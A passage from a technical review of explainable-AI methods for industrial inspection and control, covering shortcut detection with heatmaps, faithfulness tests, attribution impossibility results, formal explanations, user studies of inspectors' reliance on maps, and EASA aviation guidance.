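The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes of a second network by hand and missed a shortcut. They found it only when software grouped similar heatmaps together. The network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the images, which was usually plain blue because aeroplane photographs have so much sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. A factory could likewise group the heatmaps of all its rejected parts and inspect a few from each group. A shortcut that affects a minority of parts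 would be easier to find this way than in a random sample.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested post hoc explanations with planted shortcuts. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of images and trained networks on them. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. For a normal network, the figure had to be below 10%.

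They measured the similarity between maps with SSIM, treating scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for hospital tags on X-rays used to estimate children's ages.

| Method | Tagged X-ray, shortcut network: similarity to a map of the tag alone | Untagged X-ray: similarity between the two networks' maps | Tagged X-ray, normal network: similarity to a map of the tag alone |
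|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The methods highlighted the tag when it was in the picture and the network relied on it. But maps of the normal network were also fairly similar to a map of the tag. An engineer who sees a highlighted serial number should therefore cover it and run the model again before concluding that the model uses it.

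On untagged X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no clear warning, which is partly unavoidable because a map can't highlight a tag that isn't there. The two networks' gradient maps were only weakly similar, but these maps are noisy, so an engineer can't infer from low similarity that one network is defective. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

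Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants knew about possible shortcuts. The maps seem to have made people somewhat doubtful of the classifier, but not enough to reject it. The median fell to 2 only for participants who knew about possible shortcuts and saw the results of TCAV, a method that measures how much a user-chosen concept, such as stripes, affects the output.

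*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. The horse photographs support this, but people were looking at images that contained the tag, which was visible and always in much the same place. Maps seem most likely to reveal an unsuspected shortcut under those conditions.

Other shortcuts have no particular location. The product-photograph detector that Kauffmann and colleagues examined relied on fine detail throughout the image, and an ordinary heatmap didn't show why some of the relevance fell on the background. The researchers added a step that converts the image into frequencies and back, which leaves the prediction unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to each frequency. Most of the background relevance came from high frequencies, the fine detail that smoother resizing removes.

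They used the finding to repair the detector by blurring images before it processed them. After the change in resizing, the detector's F1 score was 0.93 with the repair and 0.80 without it, where F1 accounts for both missed defects and false alarms. The same repair raised the score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, from 0.85 to 0.96. This is good evidence that relevance scores can help engineers find and fix a shortcut in an industrial model, though this case required scores for frequencies as well as pixels.

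### Overlap with a defect mask

Inspection data sets often include a mask, an expert's outline of each defect. The mask shows where the defect is, not what the model used, so it isn't a known answer for a relevance map. Overlap between the two measures only plausibility. *Why Industry 5.0 Needs XAI 2.0?*, a 2023 paper on predictive maintenance by Bobek, Nowaczyk and colleagues, similarly argues that presenting experts with what they already know is closer to confirmation than explanation.

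Researchers have used the same overlap to judge both maps and models. Those who compare explanation methods usually treat low overlap as a fault in the map. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, treat it as a fault in the model:

Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − overlap between map and mask

The Clever Hans score, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's gestures, is detection accuracy minus the overlap between map and mask. Overlap is measured by cosine similarity, from 0 to 1. On photographs of toothbrushes, one detector had a detection accuracy of 0.964 and a Clever Hans score of 0.760, so the overlap was only about 0.20. Kauffmann and colleagues infer that the detector was right for the wrong reasons, which assumes that the map is faithful.

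Overlap can be low even with a perfect map and a sound model. Suppose a mask covers 100 pixels of a scratch, but the model needs only the 25 at its sharpest end. A faithful map that gives those 25 pixels equal scores and the rest zero has a cosine similarity with the mask of 25/(√25 × √100) = 0.5. If the model detects every scratch, its Clever Hans score is 0.5, even though it uses only the scratch.

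The 2020 paper is more convincing where its explanation doesn't depend on the map. One of its detectors learns to reconstruct photographs of normal products and raises an alarm when the reconstruction differs from the original. For a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, the map highlighted fine detail around the edge instead. The researchers explain that such a detector can reconstruct the contamination more easily than some normal patterns at the edge. An engineer could check this by comparing the reconstruction with the photograph.

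Overlap between the map and the defect can test faithfulness once the model is proven to use the defect. An inspection team could prove this by adapting Zhou and colleagues' procedure. The team would take photographs of good parts, label them by coin toss, add an artificial scratch at a random position to those labelled "defective", and train a network of the type it plans to use. If the network is more than 95% accurate on new photographs, it must be using the scratches, and a map that puts most of its relevance elsewhere is probably wrong. The team could repeat this with a small mark in the corner instead of a scratch to see whether the maps would reveal a shortcut.

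This would test the explanation method on specially trained networks, and the production network may behave differently. To find out whether the production network uses a real scratch, the team can replace the scratch with clean metal from a photograph of a good part and see whether the network now accepts the part.

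## What a faithful map still does not show

If a relevance map passes all the tests described so far (deletion with sensible fill values, randomisation, small disturbances and a dry run with planted features), an engineer can be fairly sure that it reflects what the model uses. That is only the second of the four steps from map to trust. Even a perfect map leaves out a good deal about the model and more about the plant.

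### Two models with the same map

Take a model that scores the risk of a reactor overheating from a single reading, the percentage by which a feed valve is open. The valve is 60% open today, and the reference input is a closed valve. Two possible models give these scores, with straight lines between the values shown:

| Valve opening | 0% | 40% | 60% (today) | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
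| Model B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values assign 0.6 to the valve in both models. Both methods are complete, which means their scores must add up to the difference between today's output and the reference output. The valve is the only input, so it receives the whole difference. Closing the valve lowers the output by exactly 0.6, so the map meets the agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues for that change. But the map doesn't help an operator who wants to open the valve to 70%, because doing so raises the risk in Model A and lowers it in Model B.

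Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem applies generally to methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone. The result also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to contain pairs such as A and B, which they call "moderately rich". Neural networks easily meet this condition.

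Suppose a user has to choose between two statements about the model's behaviour near today's input, such as "opening the valve further raises the risk" and "opening it further lowers the risk". Whatever rule the user applies to the scores,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the probability of choosing the first statement when it is true, and specificity is the probability of choosing the second when it is true, each for the least favourable model in the class. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so the scores can't guarantee any improvement on guessing. In the valve example, both models have the same map, so the user's rule chooses "raises" with the same probability, *q*, for both. It is right with probability *q* for Model A and 1 − *q* for Model B, and these add up to 1, as with the coin.

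The result also applies to identifying spurious features and to algorithmic recourse, which means finding a change to the input that would change the decision. It is consistent with the findings from the simulated steel furnace, where SHAP was a poor guide to the effect of adjusting a setting.

The theorem doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, because dividing the score by the change in the input then gives the slope (here 0.6/60 = 0.01 per percentage point). It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete. The gradient correctly gives +0.01 for Model A and −0.01 for Model B, but it is reliable only for small changes. In Model B, it predicts that closing the valve to 20% would raise the risk to 1.0, when the risk would actually fall to 0.4.

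The theorem is also a worst-case result, so SHAP values may still be informative about typical trained models, many of which may be much closer to linear than Model B. An engineer who wants to rely on SHAP values for this purpose has to show that the model is nearly linear over the range in question. Showing this probably requires running the model often enough to answer the operator's question without a map.

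Bilodeau and colleagues recommend roughly this approach. They advise users to define the task exactly and then run the model repeatedly, which can work better than many complex attribution methods. For the valve, ten runs between 61% and 70% would be enough. With many inputs, an engineer can sample settings at random from the permitted range. If 1% of them lead to a dangerous output, 299 runs have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Rarer problems need more runs or a targeted search.

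### How inputs combine

A map has one score per input, so it can't show whether the inputs work separately or together. Suppose two sensors both read 1, the reference is 0 for each, and the alarm score follows one of three rules:

| Alarm score | Scores for *p* and *t* | Alarm score if one sensor sticks at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, *p* + *t*) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| (*p* + *t*)/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
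| *p* × *t* | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same map for all three alarms. Yet the first alarm would still work if a sensor failed, while the third would fail silently. A safety engineer needs to know which alarm the plant has, and can find out by setting each sensor's reading to 0 in turn.

Heatmaps of images and signals show which regions matter, but not which properties of those regions matter. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read electrocardiograms, gives the example of a highlighted T-wave, one of the bumps in each heartbeat. The network might be using the wave's height, shape or timing. Similarly, if a heatmap shows a red patch over a scratch, the network might be responding to the scratch's length, its depth or the glare along its edge.

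When inputs are collinear, meaning that they move together, even their order of importance is doubtful. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. If two collinear sensors play the same part in the process, every model that ranks the first above the second has an equally accurate counterpart that reverses them. In simulated data where two inputs contributed equally, the order of their SHAP scores flipped about half the time, and switching to another version of SHAP did not help. It is sensible to report such sensors as tied or to score them as a group.

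### Accurate predictions and the real mechanism

Engineers also use maps to learn about the process itself, for instance what wears an engine out. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation don't justify such conclusions.

Reliability tests compare the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves how the real process works inside, so even together they cannot show that the model works the same way. Oh and Jin develop this point through three cases.

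One set of networks detected a viral infection from chest X-rays. Faithful maps highlighted lung tissue but also the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Swapping those letters between positive and negative images changed the output much more than swapping random patches of the same size. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps did not show whether the letters or the lung tissue was spurious. Only someone who knew what radiologists examine and where the images came from could tell.

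In the second case, the misleading feature matches the correct answer in all the data available for testing. Suppose sick patients always lie differently on the table. A network that uses posture and one that uses the disease then make identical predictions, and more data of the same kind can't tell the networks apart. A sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would distinguish them, but researchers would have to create that case deliberately and know enough about the disease to do so.

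In the third case, the model gives the right output for every possible input but computes it differently from how the real process produces it. A faithful explanation describes the model's computation, so a scientist who reads it as the real mechanism is wrong. A colleague with equally good evidence might happen to have a model that works the way the process does.

The third case matters more to science than to safety. Oh and Jin accept that a reliable model can justify belief in its predictions without explaining the mechanism, and an airline that only needs to know when to remove an engine could use a model that was always right. The case would matter to safety if someone used the map to decide what to change in the engine. Suppose exhaust temperature rises because a compressor is worn, and a model relies on that temperature to predict the engine's remaining life. A faithful map would highlight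 exhaust temperature, but cooling the exhaust would not repair the compressor.

One reply is to build the known causes into the model, so that a faithful explanation has to describe them. Oh and Jin object that the knowledge then comes from the model's designers and covers only the steps they specified. That objection is fair if the aim is discovery, but it matters less to an industrial team, since engineers often know the physics already and would rather use it than rediscover it. Oh and Jin also allow a weaker use of maps, as a source of hypotheses to check against theory or experiment.

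### An aircraft on a taxiway

Their argument can be tested on an aviation model. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) trained a network to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway, so that a controller could steer the aircraft back. Its input is a greyscale image of 27 × 54 pixels from a camera on the right wing. In the six examples shown in the paper, the estimate is within 0.2 metres of the true distance.

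The explanation for each image is a set of pixels. If those pixels keep their values, changes of up to 5% in the others are guaranteed not to move the estimate by more than a fixed amount. The sets mostly follow the centreline and a more distant line. In some images they also include an area at the bottom middle, which the researchers suggest the network checks for the absence of a centreline.

This looks like good evidence that the network measures the aircraft's position from the painted lines, but it does not rule out other cues. Suppose a seam in the concrete always runs beside the centreline at the airport in the data. A network that located the seam would be just as accurate there, and in such a coarse image its explanation might cover nearly the same pixels. It could then fail on a taxiway without seams. An engineer could settle this by editing the images to move the line and leave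 the seam where it is. Oh and Jin's second case applies here, because the engineer has to suspect the seam before designing the test.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that modest changes, such as a change in brightness with the weather, will not compromise taxiing. This doesn't follow from their guarantee, because a change in brightness alters every pixel, including those that the guarantee requires to stay fixed. A pixel normally joins the fixed set because the verification software found that changing it and the pixels already judged irrelevant by up to 5% could move the estimate too far. If the set contains any such pixel, the network is not robust to every change of up to 5% in the image.

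### From one output to the operating domain

The taxiing guarantee, like a relevance map, applies to one image at a time. The operating domain also includes images taken in rain, in low sun and over worn paint. Explaining a hundred images, even well, doesn't show how the model behaves on the others, and teams tend to choose examples that look convincing.

Some methods do cover a whole region of inputs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang illustrate several with a small network that has two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, and two outputs, *y₁* and *y₂*. They prove that *y₁* is at least as large as *y₂* for every pair of inputs between −1 and 1. When a property doesn't hold everywhere, software can sometimes prove that it holds for at least a proportion *P* of the region:

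(volume of inputs with a safe output) / (total volume of inputs) ≥ *P*

However, volume is a poor measure of how often conditions occur. Even if the property holds for 99% of the volume, the plant could spend most of its time in the remaining 1%. The problem is worse for photographs, because nearly all possible combinations of pixels are noise. Such proofs therefore seem better suited to a controller with a few bounded sensor readings than to a camera.

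### Explanations with proofs

The pixel sets in the taxiing study belong to a family of formal explanations, which consist of inputs that are provably sufficient for the output. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) developed the idea for language software. For an input *x*, a permitted change ε and a tolerance δ, a set *A* is a robust explanation if

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| ≤ δ

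for every *x′* that matches *x* on *A* and differs by at most ε on each other input. For a classifier, the requirement is that the predicted class stays the same. The explanation is optimal if removing any input from *A* would break the guarantee.

Wu and colleagues find such a set by going through the inputs one at a time. Take the alarm min(1, *p* + *t*), with both sensors at 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.4:

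1. Let *p* vary and hold *t* at 1. The alarm score stays at 1, so *p* is irrelevant.
2. Let *t* vary as well. Both sensors can now fall to 0, and so can the alarm score, so *t* goes into the explanation.

The result is {*t*}. Starting with *t* would have given {*p*}, and both answers are correct. Either sensor is irrelevant while the other is fixed, but the two are not irrelevant together. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *FAME* about freeing several inputs at once. For the alarm *p* × *t*, the procedure gives {*p*, *t*} in either order, so formal explanations can distinguish two alarms that have identical maps. But the procedure also gives {*p*, *t*} for (*p* + *t*)/2, so formal explanations don't fully describe how inputs combine either.

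*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) notes that an "optimal" explanation is guaranteed only to contain no input that can be dropped, and a different set might have fewer inputs. The choice of ε matters even more. When Wu and colleagues allowed changes of only 1% to an image of a handwritten 0, every pixel was irrelevant and the explanation was empty.

The proofs are also slow to compute. The usual procedure needs many queries to verification software (*Explaining, Fast and Slow*, 2025), and each query can take exponentially long in the worst case. The table gives average results for VeriX and two later systems, FAME and FaVeX. Researchers at Airbus helped develop FAME, and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) introduced FaVeX.

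| System | Images | Permitted change per pixel | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | Handwritten digits | 5% | 181 | 2.9 minutes |
| VeriX | Traffic signs | 0.5% | 357 | 14 minutes |
| FAME | Traffic signs | 1% | 322 | 7 seconds |
| FaVeX, standard definition | Small colour photographs | 6% | 731 | 7.1 hours |
| FaVeX, relaxed definition | Small colour photographs | 6% | 733 | 1.8 hours |

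The networks differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the systems. The FaVeX rows cover only three images and are for a network with about 230,000 nonlinear units, much larger than is usual in this research. Each image has 1,024 pixels, so the explanation takes up more than 70% of it. An inspector would learn little from a heatmap that highlighted so much of a part.

The relaxed definition separates pixels that the software proved to matter from those where it ran out of time. On average, the software found a change that altered the network's answer for 467 of the 733 pixels and reached no conclusion about the other 266. With the standard definition, it found no such changes, so the large explanation may have consisted mostly of pixels it ran out of time to check.

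Explanations are quickly becoming faster to compute. On one traffic-sign network, Boumazouza and colleagues computed an explanation in 7.4 seconds, while an improved version of VeriX took 185 seconds and produced a slightly larger one. Confirming that nothing more could be dropped from the explanation took 138 seconds. They also produced explanations for a small residual network, a type closer to those used in industrial inspection.

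Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, a faster method that selects patches of an image without proof. When they pasted each Anchors explanation onto 1,000 other images, the original prediction held every time for only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations. This is good evidence against treating those patches as sufficient for the prediction, but weaker evidence for VeriX, because its guarantee covers only pixel changes of 5% or less and would not hold on a new background either. In a factory, a new lamp or an oil stain can easily change a pixel by more than that.

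### Models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should rely on inherently interpretable models, such as short lists of rules or scoring systems with a few terms, instead of post-hoc explanations of black-box models. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the same as the black box, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also argued that for tabular data with meaningful features, simple models are often as accurate as complex ones, although they can take more work and expertise to build.

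*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that an interpretable model also only approximates the world, just as a post-hoc explanation approximates a model. It adds that scientists regularly learn from imperfect models, but need to know where the approximation is inaccurate.

The reply works for science but leaves out a difference that matters for safety. An interpretable model is the one that runs in the plant, so the engineer can read its rule even if that rule describes the reactor badly. An error in a post-hoc map hides the rule actually in use. If either valve model had been written out as a formula, the operator would have seen at once what happens at 70%.

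Readable models can still rely on shortcuts, and people can still misread them. The model that subtracts a floor sensor's reading from a bearing sensor's is simple, but its negative weight could mislead an engineer who didn't know about the press. Readable models also suit some tasks much better than others. A few dozen sensor readings are already meaningful features, but a photograph has thousands of pixels, and a short rule about individual pixels would be useless. Something, usually a neural network, has to turn the pixels into features first.

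Guide Labs tries to avoid this choice by training a large network so that its explanations are faithful. Its language model, Steerling-8B, sends its computation through a layer of named concepts just before the output. The output is an exact sum of contributions from that layer, including a remainder that the named concepts don't capture. The layer contains 4% of the model's parameters. Madsen and colleagues report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

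Labelling the concepts also takes work. The company built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and annotated over a trillion tokens of text with them. An inspection model would need far fewer concepts, perhaps "scratch", "stain", "glare" and a few dozen others, but someone would have to mark them in the training photographs. The sum would then show exactly how much "scratch" added to a rejection, but not whether the part of the network labelled "scratch" responds only to scratches. The team would still have to test that on unscratched parts that are stained or brightly lit.

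## What relevance maps do to the judgement of inspectors and operators

A faithful relevance map can still lead to a bad decision if the person reading it draws the wrong conclusion. In inspection and process control, the inspector or operator often has the final say on whether to act on the model's output, which may be shown with a map. Following a wrong output is called over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is called under-reliance. Reliance is calibrated when people follow correct outputs and overrule wrong ones.

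In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) distinguish reliance from trust. Reliance is behaviour that researchers can observe, for example by asking people for their own judgement, showing them the model's, and counting how often they switch to it. Questionnaires measure only reported trust, and people may rely on a system without trusting it.

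For a yes-or-no decision, let *a* be how often people follow the model when it is right, *o* how often they overrule it when it is wrong, and *r* how often the model is right. Then

share of correct decisions = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *o*

Suppose a model is right about 98% of parts. Adding a map raises *a*, the share of its correct results that inspectors accept, from 90% to 95%, but lowers *o*, the share of its wrong results that they override, from 60% to 40%. The share of correct decisions rises from 89.4% to 93.9%, even though inspectors catch fewer of the model's mistakes. If those mistakes are missed cracks, more cracked parts leave the factory. Researchers therefore have to report both rates, because average accuracy can hide over-reliance.

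### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The best evidence for heatmaps comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. For *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues gave factory workers 35 minutes to judge 200 photographs of printed circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. Every worker saw the model's quality score, from 0 to 100. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could be wrong. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. The final sample was 48 workers with an average of 13.8 years' experience.

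The researchers ran a similar experiment online with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of good items judged correctly and the share of defective (or diseased) items judged correctly.

| Result | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
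|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 26 | 61 | 52 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory, heatmaps raised workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) without slowing them down. Most of the gain came from workers overruling the model less often when it was right. On its own, the model was right about 195 of the 200 boards and had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers who saw only its score did worse than that, overruling about 13 of its correct predictions on average, compared with about 3 for workers with heatmaps.

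The evidence that heatmaps helped workers catch the model's mistakes is weaker, because there were only five to catch: three good boards that the model flagged and two defective ones that it passed. The difference between the groups is statistically significant but amounts to about half a board per worker, and a different set of five mistakes might have given a different result.

Radiologists with heatmaps had a balanced accuracy 4.7 points higher (1.1 to 8.3) than those without, but they overruled fewer of the wrong predictions. There were again only five wrong predictions, so this difference may be due to chance. Senoner and colleagues attribute the benefit of heatmaps to experts following correct predictions more often and overruling wrong ones more often, but the radiologists' results fit only the first part of that explanation.

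Senoner and colleagues describe how they made the heatmaps but report no test of their faithfulness. According to the supplement to the study's 2024 preprint, the factory model compares each photograph with photographs of faultless boards, and the heatmap colours the places where they differ. The heatmap therefore probably reflects the model's score fairly closely. For the X-rays, the researchers used Grad-CAM and compared its heatmaps with those from DeepLIFT and LRP on eight images, finding average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63. These correlations show that the methods highlighted similar regions, but they do not establish that the heatmaps were faithful.

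No group saw heatmaps unrelated to the model, so the workers may have benefited because the heatmaps reflected the model's calculation, or simply because they pointed to defects. When the researchers repeated the factory task with people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the workers. This suggests that people needed little knowledge of circuit boards to benefit, which fits the explanation that the heatmaps simply pointed to defects.

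### Highlights in the wrong place

A map that helps by directing attention can also direct it to the wrong place. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, studied this with a simulated chocolate factory. They wrote the verdicts and placed the highlights by hand instead of using a real model. In each of two experiments, 30 members of a university's participant pool had five seconds to decide whether a mould of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty one. Participants always saw a verdict first ("faulty" or "okay"). In one half of the trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty".

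The table gives the error rates from the second experiment, which used only fractures, the hardest fault to see.

| Mould | Verdict | Position of the box | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Faulty | On the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Faulty | Faulty | On an intact bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Faulty | Okay | No box | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Intact | Faulty | On an intact bar | 9.5% | 6.7% |
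| Intact | Okay | No box | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the top two rows are statistically significant. Over all trials, boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, because far more boxes were on the fault than on an intact bar of a faulty mould. But when the box was in the wrong place, participants missed more than half of the faults.

Eye tracking helps explain why. With a misplaced box, participants searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds and looked at the real fault in 54% of trials, compared with 2.6 seconds and 75% without one. Many seem to have checked the marked bar, found it intact and concluded that the whole mould was fine. The verdict was correct, so the misplaced box caused under-reliance.

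A faithful map could mislead an inspector in the same way. For example, a model might reject a cracked part because of glare at the opposite edge. A faithful map would highlight the glare, and the inspector, seeing nothing wrong there, would pass the part. An unfaithful map that happened to highlight the crack would lead the inspector to reject it.

The experiment also shows that a map can help without being faithful to a model. Errors fell to 1.9% when boxes marked the fault, although there was no model behind the boxes.

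At these error rates, boxes would reduce the average number of missed faults among moulds with a "faulty" verdict even if half the boxes were misplaced, although in practice people would probably learn to ignore such unreliable boxes. Still, a better average is weak evidence that inspectors can safely follow any particular map.

### When faithfulness matters to the reader

Whether faithfulness affects people's performance seems to depend on what they are judging. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of relevance maps for images. People judged the image in some studies, as an inspector does, and the model in others, for instance by predicting its answers or finding its biases. Overall, maps had no effect more often than they helped. They usually helped people judge images only when the model was right, and mostly helped people judge the model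 when it was wrong.

A few of these studies compared real maps with altered or unrelated ones. People who estimated ages from photographs of faces were no more accurate with real maps than with distorted ones. In a simple classification task, real maps were no more useful than maps of visually striking areas, computed without the model. But when people had to predict the model's answers, they did worse with maps computed without the model than with no map, and real maps were more helpful.

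Faithfulness therefore seems to matter more to an engineer deciding whether to approve a model than to an inspector looking for a scratch, who needs the map to highlight it. Müller also notes that faithfulness scores typically differ from how well people perform with the maps, so a good deletion score doesn't show that inspectors will make better decisions. Stumpf and colleagues recommend checking fidelity before running a user study, which makes sense as long as the team then runs the study.

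The review's disappointing results are compatible with the factory experiment. Müller expects maps to help most when the task depends on knowing where to look, as the circuit board workers' task did, but had to leave out studies of finding a target in an image. Those studies compared people who had a model and maps with people who had neither, so they could not separate the maps' effect from the model's. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* counts 76 positive results among 87 comparisons of people with and without AI, but finds that explanations and uncertainty displays had both good and bad effects.

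### Accepting wrong advice

Several studies suggest that explanations make people more likely to accept a model's advice, whether or not it is correct. Gagan Bansal and others reported this effect in 2021, and Müller's review includes similar results for relevance maps. In one study, maps led medical experts to diagnose disease in normal images. In another, well-positioned and easily interpreted maps led people to agree with the model even when it was wrong. Making a map more plausible may therefore increase over-reliance.

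*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with written explanations, found a more ambiguous pattern. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be chance. The paper counts the overall result as an improvement in appropriate reliance, but warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct from incorrect advice.

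*Adjust for Trust* (2025) offers a possible reason, citing earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining them closely. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to reduce under-reliance. A factory would need some way to detect low trust, such as checking whether an inspector has just overruled several correct verdicts.

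Another option is to show similar past cases. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment with non-experts on one table task and one text task. Similar examples improved performance, but relevance maps did not, and on the table task people with maps did worse than the control group. Müller also found that examples usually outperformed maps. An inspection screen could show photographs of a few similar parts with their confirmed verdicts, though the inspector would still need some indication of where to look.

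### Fourteen control-room operators

Operators of process plants work with changing sensor readings, which are harder to check at a glance than a photograph. For *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (2024), Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues visited two industrial sites and tested a forecasting dashboard with 14 operators. Eight controlled flotation (a way of separating minerals) in mining, and six worked in paper pulp production. The dashboard showed a transformer model's forecast, its likely range, the importance of each sensor and the underlying readings.

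The researchers measured forward simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a model's output from its explanation. They covered the forecast with a piece of paper and asked each operator to point to where it would go and say how much it would rise or fall. Only two of seven operators in one group and two of six in the other used the explanations to do this. The others looked at the sensors they normally use and predicted what the process would do instead of what the model would forecast. (These group sizes don't match the six and eight operators that the paper reports elsewhere.)

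An operator who predicts the process well will also predict a model's accurate forecasts, even without understanding the model. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend including both correct and incorrect forecasts in the test. Only someone who understands the model should be able to predict the incorrect ones.

The study measured satisfaction through interviews and a five-point questionnaire, covering matters such as usefulness, relevance and trust, but the paper reports no questionnaire scores. Satisfaction also reflects only what Stumpf and colleagues call perceived understanding, which can differ from actual understanding.

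The sample is too small to estimate how operators in general would behave. If 4 of 13 used the explanations, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 9% to 61%. Small samples can still reveal common problems. A difficulty that affects one operator in five has a 96% chance of appearing at least once among 14. All eight flotation operators struggled to find the information they needed, and follow-up questions revealed that the dashboard left out sensors they normally use. The study did not measure whether operators followed correct forecasts and rejected wrong ones, so it can't show whether the explanations improved their reliance on the forecasts.

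*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from EXPLAIN, the research project behind this study, describes another likely source of error. Importance scores often rely on correlations, while operators think about causes. An operator may therefore take a valve's high score as a reason to adjust the valve, even though the score may not show which way to adjust it, as with the two reactor models. The guidebook also warns that operators often don't distinguish a model from its explanation, although developers should evaluate the two separately. A confusing map could therefore make operators reject a good forecast.

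### Developers and their own maps

Technical training does not prevent such mistakes. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and others reported that data scientists over-trusted and misused interpretability tools, including SHAP, and that few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Müller describes similar problems among developers of image classifiers. They found maps useful for spotting bugs, but some stopped searching after finding an apparent problem in a few examples. People also tended to assume that highlighted features were relevant to the class only when the image was classified correctly.

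A company can test how maps affect its own staff by adding a control to the factory experiment. One group would see only the model's verdict, another would also see its real maps, and a third would see the verdict with maps from an edge detector that ignores the model. If the two groups with maps did equally well, any benefit from the maps would not depend on their faithfulness. The test would need many more than five of the model's real mistakes, including correct rejections where the map highlights the wrong place. Seeing so many mistakes in one session might make inspectors unusually suspicious, so it would be better to spread them over several weeks of ordinary work, with a second check on every part before it leaves the factory.

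## What aviation rules and industrial standards ask of explanations

In aviation, a company usually needs a regulator's approval before pilots, air traffic controllers or maintenance engineers can rely on a model for safety-related work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out what it expects of such models in *Concept Paper: Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, Issue 02 (March 2024). The paper is guidance, not law. It lists objectives for the company seeking approval (the applicant), and 19 of these objectives (EXP-01 to EXP-19) concern explainability. Many objectives come with an "anticipated means of compliance", a method EASA expects to accept for showing that the applicant has met the objective.

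### Explanations for engineers and for crews

EASA separates development explainability from operational explainability. Development explainability serves engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who need insight into the model's design. Operational explainability serves users such as pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers, who need understandable information about how the system reached a result.

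The distinction fits the user studies in the previous section, where faithfulness seemed to matter more to people judging a model than to people judging an image.

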